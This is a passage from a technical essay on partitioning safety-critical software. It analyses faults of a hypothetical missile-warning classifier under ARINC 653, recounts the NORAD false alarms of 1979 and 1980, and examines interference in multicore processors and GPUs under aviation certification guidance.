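The first fault is an overrun. An unusually large number of tracks arrives, and the classifier needs 41 milliseconds to score them. At 60 milliseconds the timer stops it with 11 milliseconds of work left, and the display program starts on time with the previous scores. The classifier resumes at 130 milliseconds and finishes at 141. The display program reads the new scores at 160, which is 100 milliseconds late, but neither it nor the radar program loses any running time. If the classifier had a deadline at 65 milliseconds, the operating system would not act on the missed deadline until 130, because under ARINC 653 it handles such errors only in the partition's own window.

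However, taking the processor away from the classifier does not release anything else it was using. If the classifier had locked a shared disk, the display program might get its full 20 milliseconds and still be unable to read a file. This is another reason to give shared devices their own partition.

The backlog also grows while the number of tracks stays high, because every frame brings 41 milliseconds of work and the classifier has time for only 30. If the tracks arrive through a queuing port long enough to hold them, the classifier will be about 3.7 seconds behind after ten seconds. With a sampling port, it would skip some sets of tracks but always start on the newest. Partitioning protects the other partitions in both cases, but the crew would be much better off with the sampling port.

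The second fault is a crash. At 38 milliseconds the classifier divides by zero, and the hardware passes control to the kernel. The classifier's error handler triggers a restart, which takes 200 milliseconds of processor time because the program must reload its weights. The restart can use only the classifier's own windows, so it finishes at 658 milliseconds, and new scores reach the display at 760. Everything else runs on schedule. Until then, the last good scores remain in the display's port. If the integrator set the port's time limit at 250 milliseconds, the operating system marks them as out of date starting with the display's third reading after the crash, at 260 milliseconds.

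If the classifier keeps crashing, the health monitor can shut it down. The classifier's window stays in the schedule, so the processor is idle for 30 milliseconds in every 100. Xen Project's *ARINC653 Scheduler* documents the same behaviour in an open-source system, which runs an idle program in place of a missing one. Giving the time to the display program would make that program run differently depending on whether the classifier was working, which breaks Rushby's criterion. The Xen Project's *What is the ARINC653 Scheduler?* advises against the fixed schedule where isolation is not a priority, because it reduces performance.

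The third fault is a stray write. A mistake in the classifier's arithmetic produces an address in the display program's memory, where the classifier has no write permission. The memory management unit blocks the write, so the display program's data do not change, and alerts the kernel. The health monitor then handles the fault like the crash.

But the same mistake could produce an address inside the classifier's own memory, where it stores its weights. The hardware allows that write because a program can change its own data. The classifier then keeps running on time with corrupted weights, and no alarm goes off. It might score a real missile at 0.05 or a patch of sunlit cloud at 0.97, and send that score to the display in the correct format.

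### Why the operating system needs the highest level

The partitioning in these examples depends on the kernel and the hardware beneath it. If the kernel loads the wrong memory table, even a trivial program can overwrite the tracks. Rushby therefore argues that the partitioning must be at least as trustworthy as the most critical function it protects. If the tracks program is level A and a program that records the crew's shifts is level D, the kernel must meet level A.

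This is expensive, which is a strong reason to keep the kernel small. Rushby prefers a kernel that does little more than separate the partitions, with each partition containing its own copy of any other operating-system services it needs. A fault in one copy then affects only that partition.

The hardware is harder to deal with, because aviation companies often buy processors designed for speed rather than simplicity. Rushby cites a count of 102 reported bugs in versions of Intel's 80x86 processors up to 1995, and reports that an ordinary program could halt some chips. Radiation can also flip a bit in the memory management unit, which might send every memory access by a partition to the wrong place.

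ARINC states that compliance with ARINC 653 does not assure robust partitioning. Rapita Systems likewise says that the specification defines what partitioning does but not how to provide assurance of it. *Robust Resource Partitioning Approach for ARINC 653 RTOS* (2023) lists how to verify that partitions are isolated in memory among the questions the standard leaves open.

One approach is mathematical proof. In work for NASA, DiVito (1998) used techniques from computer security to define partitioning formally, then applied the definition to three candidate designs, which were simplified versions of features in real systems. Such a proof can expose a flaw in a design, but it does not show that a finished product matches the design.

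### What DO-297 adds

Regulators also had to decide how to approve a computer whose programs came from several companies. Rushby noted in *Modular Certification* (2001) that regulators certified aircraft as a whole and had no established basis for certifying a software component separately. In principle, a change to one program on a shared computer could require regulators to reassess all of them.

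DO-297, guidance produced by a joint US and European committee in 2005, lets the regulator accept a system in stages. The regulator can accept the computer and its operating system first, then each program, then the combined system, and finally the installation of that system in the aircraft. DO-297 also covers changes to a part and its reuse on another aircraft. Each company supplies the evidence for its own part, and the integrator must show that the parts work together. The aircraft as a whole still needs certification, but the regulator does not have to re-examine evidence it has already accepted.

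This would be convenient when a program contains a neural network, which its developer may want to retrain every few months. If the new version fits the same time window, memory and ports, the evidence that it cannot corrupt the display program still holds. But its scores will differ from the old ones, so the integrator would have to recheck every program and person that uses them. A crew used to treating 0.9 as serious might find that the new network gives that score to far more tracks.

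### Correct delivery of a wrong message

The overrun, the crash and the stray write are faults of execution, in which a program stops working or uses time or memory not allotted to it. The operating system can detect them without any information about the program's purpose. The false score of 0.97 is an error of content. The message has the right length and arrives through a permitted port, so an operating system with no information about missiles cannot detect the error.

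ARINC 653 makes the receiving program responsible for deciding whether data are fit to use. The operating system must deliver messages unchanged, so altering the classifier's wrong score of 0.97 would itself be a fault. Rushby's criterion also allows the error, since a classifier on its own computer would send the same score over its own wire. Partitioning assumes that healthy programs will protect themselves from faulty data, which Rushby contrasts with computer security, where the designer assumes that any component may be hostile.

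Avionics programs have three main ways of doing so. The simplest is a range check, which rejects values that are impossible or very unlikely. It would catch a score of 1.7, but not a false 0.97. On the 737 MAX, a range check might have rejected the Ethiopian Airlines reading, but the Lion Air error was much smaller and could easily have passed. A realistic simulation of an attack would pass every range check, and in 1979 one appeared on live American warning displays.

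A freshness check rejects old data. ARINC 653 partly provides one through the time limit on a sampling port, but the operating system measures a message's age from its arrival at the port, not from the original measurement. In the overrun example, a classifier working through a long queue would deliver new scores about every 137 milliseconds on average. The operating system would mark them as valid under the 250-millisecond limit, even though they described tracks from several seconds earlier.

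The sender can solve this by attaching the time of the original measurement. Rushby prefers a proposal by the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, in which the sender instead specifies how long the value will remain accurate. The sender usually has more information about the quantity than the receiver does. If engine oil temperature can change by at most 1% of its range per second, and the receiver needs it to within 0.5%, a perfectly measured reading stays accurate enough for half a second. Neither method catches a broken detector that keeps producing new, wrong readings.

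The third check, which compares sources, is the only one of the three with much chance of catching a value that is plausible and recent but wrong. Comparing two sources can reveal an error, and comparing three can usually identify the faulty source, provided they do not share the same fault. The redesigned MCAS compares its two sensors to detect such errors. A second copy of the classifier would not help with a training mistake or a corrupted track, because both copies would be affected.

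The classifier is best checked against radar, which detects missiles in a different way. But until radar has had time to see a missile, a high score with nothing on radar could be either a false alarm or a real attack, so the display program cannot simply reject the score, but it can mark it as unconfirmed. Radar can also reveal an attack that the classifier missed, by detecting a missile it scored at 0.05, but by then the crew have lost the early warning that the satellites were supposed to give them.

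## The NORAD false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, the screens of American warning crews showed a large Soviet missile attack that existed only in a test program. In June 1980, a faulty chip caused false missiles to appear on some of the same screens twice in four days. Both faults arose at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command that processed warning data in a complex under Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado.

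### How warnings reached the crews

NORAD's computer system, called 427M, combined reports from satellites and radars and sent the results to three other command posts. These were Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and that centre's alternate in Maryland. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by two senators who investigated the June alarms (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes a second path that proved essential. The infrared satellites and the newer radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles also sent their data straight to all four posts, while the remaining sensors sent theirs only to NORAD.

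The crews discussed each doubtful report in a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior officers. The last step, a missile attack conference, would have included the president, but nobody had ever convened one. In 1979 the crews held 1,544 routine display conferences and another 78 about detections that might have been threats to North America.

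### Test data on live screens

The General Accounting Office's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) reports that someone inadvertently fed a test scenario into the live warning computers on 9 November 1979. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats a popular version in which a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) disputes this version. NORAD was using the simulated attack to test the 427M computers, and the data crossed into the regular warning display in a way that nobody could explain or reproduce. In March 1980 NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, was still unsure whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault.

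Better labels and training might stop someone from loading the wrong tape, but if test data can reach the live warning system by an unknown route, the safe course is to remove every route. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the crews' response in a memo to President Carter, preserved in Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, and the NORAD crew did not immediately recognise them as false. The Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no launches. Brown wrote that the conference judged the attack spurious in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*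 gives eight minutes between the appearance of the test data and NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way, so the two figures may refer to different events.

Accounts also differ on how far the alarm spread. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that the launch centres for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning, which is compatible with Brown's account if no order followed. But Kimball (2019) says the bomber and missile forces were on full alert. Brown had reason to reassure the president, but he wrote his top-secret memo within two weeks of the event, and it is probably the better source on what commanders ordered.

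Brown also wrote that the incident could not happen again, because NORAD now prohibited anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without coordination and warning in advance. This was a rule for people to follow, and the physical route remained open. Four months later, test data entered live channels on two consecutive days. The memos in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describe both errors. On 5 March a new radar that was still undergoing tests treated a simulated target as real and reported it to NORAD. On 6 March an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position, and test data went out as real. (One memo blames the operator, while another blames the order he received from a station in the United States.)

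On 6 March, the crews recognised the error at once because NORAD had warned everyone involved 72 hours beforehand and kept a telephone line open. These precautions limited the effect of the error but did not prevent it. On a partitioned flight computer, the integrator would have given the test program no channel to the live display, regardless of what the operators did.

NORAD went further than partitioning and built a separate test facility in Colorado Springs, which cost $16 million and began operating on 29 September 1980. It contained a functional equivalent of the 427M system and had no electrical connection to Cheyenne Mountain. GAO concluded that false alerts of the November type should not recur, because NORAD no longer tested on the live system. That seems right for NORAD's own software, but the March errors began at sensor sites, and it is not clear that a copy of NORAD's computers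 would have prevented either of them.

### A faulty chip and a message full of zeros

The June fault was in a communications multiplexer, a device that formatted the main computer's results as messages and sent them to the other command posts. It sent messages continuously, even when there was nothing to report, to show that the lines were working. These filler messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go.

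The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to 2s. In the usual computer codes, the characters 0 and 2 differ by a single bit, so a very small electrical fault can turn one into the other. A filler message reporting 000 missiles became a valid-looking report of 002 or 200. NORAD's own screen received its information by another route and did not show the false missiles, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending to the other posts.

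On 3 June, at 2:26 a.m. Washington time, SAC's display showed two missiles and soon afterwards 200. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, SAC ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft within two minutes and had them start their engines. Six minutes after the first false report, its display showed 2,020 missiles. The Pentagon's display stayed clear until twelve minutes after the first report, when it showed 200, and then 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed. The Pentagon raised its display conference to a threat assessment conference, which ended 32 minutes after the alarm began. SAC stood down a minute later.

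This may also have been the night an aide woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at about 3 a.m. to report 250 missiles and then 2,200. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The time of the call fits the June alarm, and the chip could have produced the figure 2,200, but not 250.

NORAD then tried to reproduce the fault by running the system in the same configuration while it was still connected to the other posts. The fault recurred on 6 June, when SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles and bomber crews started their engines again. The fault was in the hardware, but the second alarm reached the bombers because NORAD was again testing on a live system. Engineers had installed an automatic interrupt after 3 June to catch the error, but it failed to stop the false messages.

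GAO lists 6 June among the threat assessment conferences, probably by mistake. Hart and Goldwater do not include it, and the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, records that officers handled the event at a lower level.

The cause is less certain than in the familiar account, which blames a 46-cent chip. Brown's June memo blamed the multiplexer's minicomputer. Ten days later, in a statement reprinted in the House Committee on Government Operations' *Failures of the North American Air Defense Command's (NORAD's) Attack Warning Systems* (1981), the Pentagon blamed the circuit board between the minicomputer and the communications line. Outside experts thought it highly probable that the chip on that board was responsible, but in July Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make it fail again. Replacing zeros with 2s also cannot produce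 two of the numbers displayed. A six-second false alarm on 28 May put 9,000 missiles on the alternate command post's display, and on 6 June the Pentagon's display showed 6.

### Catching a changed digit

GAO blamed the June 1980 alarms partly on insufficient software checks of outgoing messages. The repairs included a cyclic redundancy check, a calculation that lets the receiver detect changes to a message in transit.

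As an illustration using ordinary division, suppose the sender divides the number of missiles by 7 and attaches the remainder. For 000 missiles the remainder is 0. If the chip changes the number to 200, the receiver divides 200 by 7, gets a remainder of 4, and rejects the message. A false 2,002 would get through because it is a multiple of 7. Real checks cover the whole message and use a form of binary division with a much longer divisor, which makes such coincidences rare.

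The sender must calculate the remainder before the message reaches the faulty chip, because a remainder calculated after the chip had changed 000 to 200 would match the 200. NORAD therefore also added programs that traced each message through its preparation, to confirm that the transmission matched the original input. No check of this kind would have helped in November 1979, when the computers correctly transmitted data about an attack that was not happening.

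The change to the filler messages was simpler and arguably better. NORAD replaced them with messages that reported only the condition of the line. A changed digit could still corrupt a message, but it could not produce a false report of missiles because the messages no longer included a missile count.

| Fault | Control | What the control would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test data reached live displays | Separate computers for testing | Test data entering at a sensor site |
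| A chip changed the missile count | Integrity check from original data to receiver | False data that was wrong before the check |
| Filler messages looked like attack warnings | A different format with no missile count | Errors in real warning messages |
| NORAD could not see its outgoing messages | A display of everything sent | False data that looks plausible |
| A sensor reported a launch that had not happened | A second sensor of a different kind | Events that mislead both sensors |

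GAO thought that the changes to message checking should prevent a repeat of the June alarms, and that NORAD was planning its future systems logically. It was much less satisfied with the computers. The Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had made NORAD use a standard military model with too little capacity, and as a result NORAD had postponed 49 warning requirements by 1978. GAO recommended an exemption from the standard model. NORAD expected to complete the replacement by 1988, but GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) found that no phase of the five modernization programmes was operational. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of testimony from September 1985, reported that false events had also continued.

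### What the crews could check

The crews' performance reassured officials. Brown told Carter in 1979 that the system's design put human judgment "in a position to override computer mistakes". Hart and Goldwater likewise concluded that the human part of the system had correctly evaluated the false data, and that the June alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war. GAO was less reassured, testifying in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The known events of June support the senators' conclusion about nuclear war, since no bomber even taxied, but sending bombers into the air would also have been a premature reaction.

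The crews judged correctly, but they had good evidence. In June the missile counts changed without any pattern, different posts saw different numbers, and 220 missiles had supposedly landed without exploding. The November scenario was harder to dismiss. The examples of anomalies that Brown gave Carter all involved working sensors that showed nothing.

The crews could make that comparison because engineers had given them a data path that bypassed NORAD's computers. But SAC received data from the early-warning radars for land-based missiles only through NORAD, and the 2,020 missiles on its display on 3 June appeared as a report from those radars. SAC's officers could still check the satellites, which should have detected any real launch before the radars did, and they could telephone NORAD.

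The response continued after the error was recognised. The Pentagon said recognition took two to three minutes, but the alert on 3 June lasted half an hour. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, so at that point he was following a rule much as a program would. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, because the procedure for a threat assessment conference was already under way. SAC later told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should first compare NORAD's reports with the direct sensor data.

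Crews have less evidence for judging an alarm when a sensor itself gives a false report. On 3 October 1979, a radar misidentified a rocket body falling from orbit as a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes how the alarm reached William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, who wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". By either account, the crews needed longer than that to resolve the November alarm.

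These incidents tested only the crews' ability to reject false alarms. Since every earlier alarm had been false, they had good reason to doubt a new one, and that doubt could be dangerous in a real attack. Brown worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real warning. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have handled a real attack that followed stray data. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticisms, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same errors could have been more dangerous during a crisis or a Soviet missile test.

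The warning classifier would weaken the check that worked best, which was comparing the warning with the raw sensor data. If the classifier gives a high score to sunlight on a cloud, the raw display won't reveal the error, because the satellite really has detected something and the display will show it too. With a direct path for the raw tracks, the crew could still catch a score that a faulty chip had changed, or a simulated track that had leaked into the classifier from a test.

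## Multicore processors and GPUs: where partitions leak

The fixed schedule of ARINC 653 protects the display program because only one program runs at a time. Most processors now have several cores, so the warning classifier could run on one core while the display program runs on another. The hardware still stops each program from writing to the other's memory, but the two can slow each other down. A timer cannot prevent this, because the program causing the delay is running in its own window on its own core.

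### How one core slows another

Fetching a number from main memory takes far longer than adding two numbers. Chips therefore keep recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories close to the cores. Typically each core has a small private cache, and all the cores share a larger one. If the classifier reads a large set of weights, its data can push the display program's data out of the shared cache. The display program must then fetch that data again from main memory. Its requests cross the interconnect, the chip's internal network, and wait at the memory controller behind the classifier's requests.

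The shared cache, the interconnect and the memory controller are interference channels. The FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) defines an interference channel as "a platform property that may cause interference between software applications or tasks". An integrator chooses the length of each window from the program's worst-case execution time, the longest it could take on that hardware. On a single core under a fixed schedule, engineers can estimate this time by running the program alone. With several cores, interference makes it also depend on what the other cores are doing.

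A core's private cache can be an easily overlooked channel for interference. In *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms*, Khelassi, Suchert and colleagues (2026) modelled a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap four-core computer. Besides the expected shared cache, bus and memory, their analysis flagged each core's private cache. On this chip, anything in a private cache must also be in the shared one, so when another core pushes an item out of the shared cache, the chip deletes the private copy too. They had to treat the chip's graphics processor as a single unit, partly because they lacked documentation for it.

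### What regulators expect

Aviation authorities from the Americas, Europe and Asia set out a common approach in CAST-32A, a 2016 position paper. CAST, the group that produced it, stated that the paper was not official policy. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, replaced it in Europe with its own guidance, *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors (MCPs)* (2022). The FAA followed in January 2024 with AC 20-193, which the vendor Green Hills Software describes as substantially identical to the European text.

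AC 20-193 applies when a processor has at least two active cores and any of its software, or the processor itself, is at level A, B or C. It is not law, and an applicant can propose another way to comply. Its main objectives are:

- **Planning:** identify the processor, the active cores and the software, and describe how the programs will share the chip.
- **Settings:** document the configuration, including clock speeds and the division of the cache.
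- **Interference:** find the interference channels and verify that the chosen remedies work.
- **Capacity:** verify that the combined demand on the memory and interconnect stays within their limits, even in the worst case.
- **Software:** verify that every program works correctly and finishes on time with everything else running, and test the exchanges of data between programs.
- **Failures:** detect and contain failures inside the chip, if necessary with an independent "safety net" outside it.

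At level C, the capacity and failure objectives do not apply. The applicant can also skip the interference analysis if the safety analysis does not require robust partitioning, but must then test all the software together.

An applicant who demonstrates robust partitioning may test each program and measure its worst-case execution time separately, which saves a lot of work. The applicant must show that no program can corrupt another's storage or exceed its share of the chip's resources, and that each program stays within its allotted time whether the other cores are idle or busy. Without robust partitioning, the applicant may test and time separately only those programs shown to be protected from interference. The applicant must test and time the rest on the real chip with all the other software running. The FAA considers simulation less likely to be representative because the chip's internal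 mechanisms are proprietary.

Without robust partitioning, the integrator might have to repeat the combined tests for each new version of the classifier, because a larger network could use memory more heavily and delay the display program.

### Dividing the cache

Cache partitioning reserves part of the shared cache for each core, so that one program cannot push out another's data. In *Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time* (2025), Pradhan, Ottaviano and colleagues tested it on the Rockchip RK3568, Rockchip RK3588 and NVIDIA Orin chips. They ran image-processing programs on one core while another core ran a program written to put extreme pressure on the memory.

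Partitioning usually helped, but in the worst case on the RK3568 it made almost no difference. A program that finds stable regions in an image took up to 6.2 times as long alongside an interfering program as it did alone, and 6.1 times as long with three-quarters of the cache reserved for it. The interfering program was writing long runs of data, which the chip sends past the cache straight to memory, so reserving cache space did not shorten the queue at the memory controller. When Pradhan and colleagues disabled this bypass, the slowdown fell to 2.2 times without partitioning and 1.72 times with it. One obscure setting affected the slowdown more than the partition did, which is a good reason for regulators to require applicants to document their settings.

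On the Orin, giving the program a quarter or half of its cluster's cache could make it slower than with no partitioning. The partitioning did not cover a further cache that all the chip's cores share. Placing the two programs in different clusters of cores worked much better.

### A missed deadline

Suppose the warning centre moves the classifier to a second core, where it scores one set of tracks while the tracks program prepares the next. The tracks program keeps its 30-millisecond window in every 100 milliseconds. It needs 24 milliseconds when it runs alone, so an engineer who tests it that way will find a comfortable margin of six milliseconds.

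Pradhan and colleagues measured the greatest slowdowns of a video object-tracking program on the RK3568. The following times apply those slowdowns to the tracks program, whose workload is only roughly similar.

| Neighbour's activity | Cache not partitioned | Quarter of cache reserved | Half reserved | Three-quarters reserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading memory | 1.28 × 24 = 30.7 ms | 1.17 × 24 = 28.1 ms | 1.08 × 24 = 25.9 ms | 1.09 × 24 = 26.2 ms |
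| Writing memory | 1.59 × 24 = 38.2 ms | 2.80 × 24 = 67.2 ms | 1.63 × 24 = 39.1 ms | 1.64 × 24 = 39.4 ms |

If the neighbour only reads, the tracks program narrowly misses its deadline without partitioning and meets it with any of the three partitions. If the neighbour writes, the program misses the deadline every time, and reserving only a quarter of the cache makes the delay much worse.

In the 38.2-millisecond case, the tracks program has to finish in its next window, at 108.2 milliseconds, so the classifier receives the tracks 84 milliseconds later than planned. The backlog grows for as long as the cause lasts, as it does when the classifier overruns on a single core.

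The integrator could extend the window to 40 milliseconds, but the core would be idle for 16 of them whenever the neighbour was quiet. At the 6.2-fold slowdown, the program would need 149 milliseconds, longer than the whole schedule. Even 149 milliseconds would not be a proven worst case, because another combination of programs might cause a longer delay.

### Limiting memory traffic and switching cores off

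A bandwidth limiter counts each core's memory requests and pauses any core that exceeds its allowance. The allowance is hard to choose because main memory is divided into banks. Banks work in parallel, but requests to the same bank have to wait for one another. In the worst case every request goes to one bank, so a designer can guarantee only the bandwidth of a single bank. *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time System* (2026) reports that this guaranteed bandwidth is surprisingly small and has hardly changed between generations of memory.

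A limiter that assumes the worst case therefore severely slows the less critical programs, even when their requests are spread across many banks. Limiting each bank separately gave those programs 5.74 times as much throughput on average, while still protecting the critical ones. The shared cache can be a bottleneck in the same way. A program with its own reserved space in the cache may still have to wait to use it, so *Per-Bank Bandwidth Regulation of Shared Last-Level Cache for Real-Time Systems* (2024) treats access to the cache as a separate problem from space in it.

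The simplest remedy is to use one core and switch off the rest, which removes interference between cores but wastes most of the chip. The loss is hard to quantify. ASDNews' *Collins Aerospace Receives First-Ever FAA Approval to Increase Cockpit Processing Power* (2024) reports the company's claim that its cockpit display, with every core enabled, has 75% more capability than traditional single-core processors. By that figure, returning to one core would lose about 43% of the capability. But the claim is promotional and compares the display with older processors, not with the same chip running on one core.

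Khelassi and colleagues propose a less drastic option, which is to measure how much each pair of programs slows each other and schedule the worst pairs at different times. This keeps some of the benefit of several cores, though the measurements would need repeating whenever a program changed substantially. US Air Force rules for nuclear weapon software also include a warning about multicore chips.

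### Why GPUs are harder to schedule

Most neural networks run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform thousands of simple calculations in parallel. The ordinary processor, or CPU, sends the GPU a series of jobs, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. NVIDIA calls these jobs kernels, which are unrelated to the kernel of an operating system.

*Hummingbird* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's GPUs do not let users interrupt a job after submitting it or control how the hardware schedules the work inside it. In the paper's tests of a language model on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU, single jobs took between 5 microseconds and 7.49 milliseconds. In the warning centre, the ARINC 653 timer could stop the classifier's code on the CPU at 60 milliseconds, but a job already on the GPU would keep running. If the display program needed the same GPU to draw the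 screen, it could lose more than a third of its 20-millisecond window to one long job.

Hu and colleagues address this by splitting long jobs into pieces of up to about 400 microseconds, so that urgent work can start between them. The share of urgent requests that met their time limit then fell by less than 1% compared with running alone. However, they set the limit at the 99th percentile of the time the urgent program took alone, so about one request in 100 would be late even with no neighbour. That rate is acceptable for a chatbot, but a classifier that produced ten sets of scores a second would be late about once every ten seconds, so this limit is a poor basis for a hard deadline.

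The CPU and GPU share even more on embedded chips, where they use the same physical memory, whereas a separate graphics card has its own. *Ripple* (2026) reports measurements on one such chip, the GB10. The CPU read memory at about 150 gigabytes a second while the GPU's data fitted in the GPU's own cache. When that data spilled into main memory, the CPU's rate fell to about 85 gigabytes a second, even though the CPU itself was running as fast as before and its programs had not changed. A program limited by memory would therefore take about 1.8 times as long.

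Shared memory can also give wrong results. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing CPU-GPU Memory Sharing over Unified Memory Architecture*, studied four chips on which the GPU could get up-to-date data from the CPU's caches, but the CPU could not get it from the GPU's. If a programmer forgets to have the GPU write its results to main memory, the CPU may read an old value. In the warning centre, the display program could show an earlier score as if it were new. Yang and colleagues add that manufacturers hide some of the relevant settings in closed-source drivers, which would make it hard for an applicant to document them.

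The FAA guidance exempts interactions between cores linked only by conventional data buses, including graphics processors (GPUs) controlled by another core. The exemption doesn't apply to cores that share memory, however, so it probably doesn't cover GPUs on embedded chips, and the safer reading is that they still need an interference analysis.

GPUs can also produce slightly different outputs from the same input. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. With rounding to three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, but adding 0.4 to 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A GPU divides a long sum among many parallel workers, and some programs combine the partial sums in whatever order they finish. The differences are usually tiny, but a score could be 0.8999 in one run and 0.9001 in the next, on either side of a crew's threshold of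 0.9. Developers can often force a fixed order, though the program then runs more slowly. Otherwise, testers can't simply compare each output with a stored answer and have to decide how much variation to accept.

### Partitioning a GPU

NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service lets programs run on a GPU at the same time, but they share its memory, bandwidth and main cache. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) adds that the service does not isolate errors, so one program's fault may affect another. Green Contexts, a newer NVIDIA feature, reserves some of the GPU's cores for each program but leaves the memory shared.

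Reserving cores is not enough, as a formula in *PairSight* (2026) shows. It approximates the time a GPU operation takes as

T ≈ T_compute + N_miss × (L_base + Q_shared)

Here T_compute is the time spent calculating, N_miss is the number of requests to the shared cache and memory, L_base is the normal delay per request, and Q_shared is the extra delay per request caused by other programs. Suppose an operation calculates for 10 milliseconds and waits for 50,000 requests at 100 nanoseconds each. Running alone, it takes 15 milliseconds. If other programs add 150 nanoseconds to each request, it takes 22.5 milliseconds, even though it still has all its reserved cores. An operation that makes few requests, or can calculate while it waits, slows down much less.

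Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) is the strongest option, because the hardware divides the memory as well as the cores. According to *Flex-MIG* (2025), an A100 can have up to seven instances, each with its own cores, main cache and memory. But *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025) reports that the instances still share the PCIe connection and a table of recent address translations. The PCIe connection carries data between the GPU and the rest of the computer, and the GPU uses the table to find data in its memory. If one program fills the table with its own entries, the others have to wait while the GPU looks theirs up again.

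Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, compared these methods. They ran one image-recognition network at the highest rate it could sustain, gradually increased the load from a second network, and counted how often the first missed its deadline. With MIG on an A100, medium-sized networks missed almost no deadlines, but large networks missed some at high loads, so the isolation was good but incomplete.

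MIG was not available on the small Jetson Orin Nano, so the tests there used Green Contexts to give each network half of the GPU's cores. Even without interference, this cut the highest sustainable rate of ConvNeXt-Large, the largest network tested, from 33 images a second to 18. When both halves were busy, the board approached its 20-watt power limit and the GPU's clock speed dropped to nearly half. Each network could therefore slow the other through the shared power limit, even though they ran on separate cores. With the same number of cores and a fixed clock speed on a larger board with more power, the isolation was almost ideal.

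### Three places to run the classifier

The warning centre could run the classifier in a partition on the shared computer, on a dedicated accelerator attached to that computer, or on a separate machine.

| Hosting | What the classifier still shares | What the integrator must show | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition | Cache, memory and interconnect, and perhaps a GPU | Every program meets its deadlines when all the others are busy | Extensive analysis and testing, some of it repeated for new networks |
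| Dedicated accelerator | The host's CPU and the connection to it | The host can supply data on time, and the transfers do not delay other programs | Another chip, with its own evidence |
| Separate box | A narrow data link | The display program can cope with late, missing or excessive messages | More equipment, power and spares |

A partition needs the least equipment but the most supporting evidence. It would be reasonable for a small neural network running on the CPU, but much harder to justify for one that shares a GPU with the display.

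A dedicated accelerator removes competition for the GPU, but the accelerator still depends on the host's CPU. *Blink* (2026) reports a test in which a language model had an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU, to itself. When a file-compression program kept the host's CPU busy, the model's throughput fell by a factor of 3.8, and the 99th-percentile wait for its first output increased by up to 139 times. The classifier would need much less from its CPU than a language-model server does, so these figures do not apply to it directly, but any accelerator that relies on a shared CPU for its instructions has the same weakness.

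Developers also need separate evidence for the accelerator. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) expects aviation regulators to require predictable timing, traceability, and proof that translating the network into machine instructions preserves its meaning. Designers may use approximate arithmetic to make an accelerator faster, and *Efficient and Mathematically Robust Operations for Certified Neural Networks Inference* (2024) describes the conflict between that speed and numerical accuracy. Developers would therefore need to test the network on the accelerator itself, because the network's scores there could differ from those on the computer that trained it.

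A separate box returns to the older federated design. Its link could be very slow: if the box reports on 200 tracks ten times a second, using 16 bytes for each track's number, time, score and error check, it needs 32 kilobytes a second. The display program would read a fixed number of messages at fixed times, so a faulty box could not take more of the program's time. The developer could also change the neural network or replace the GPU without affecting the timing of any other program.

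An airborne command post would face the same pressure to save hardware as an airliner. In a building, another box is a minor expense, so putting the classifier in a separate box is probably the best choice for a warning centre. That box might not need a GPU. The classifier reads a short list of positions and brightness values rather than video, so its network could be small enough to run on a single CPU core, where its timing would be much easier to verify.

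## Lower levels through independence: ARP4754 and ISO 26262

Putting the warning classifier in a separate box does not lower its criticality level. Its developer can argue for a lower level only by showing that something else would also have to fail before anyone was harmed. The rules for that argument are in ARP4754, a set of guidelines from the engineering society SAE, for aircraft and in ISO 26262 for cars. Both depend on independence between the classifier and whatever else would have to fail, but neither provides a way to measure it.

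### One level A or two level B

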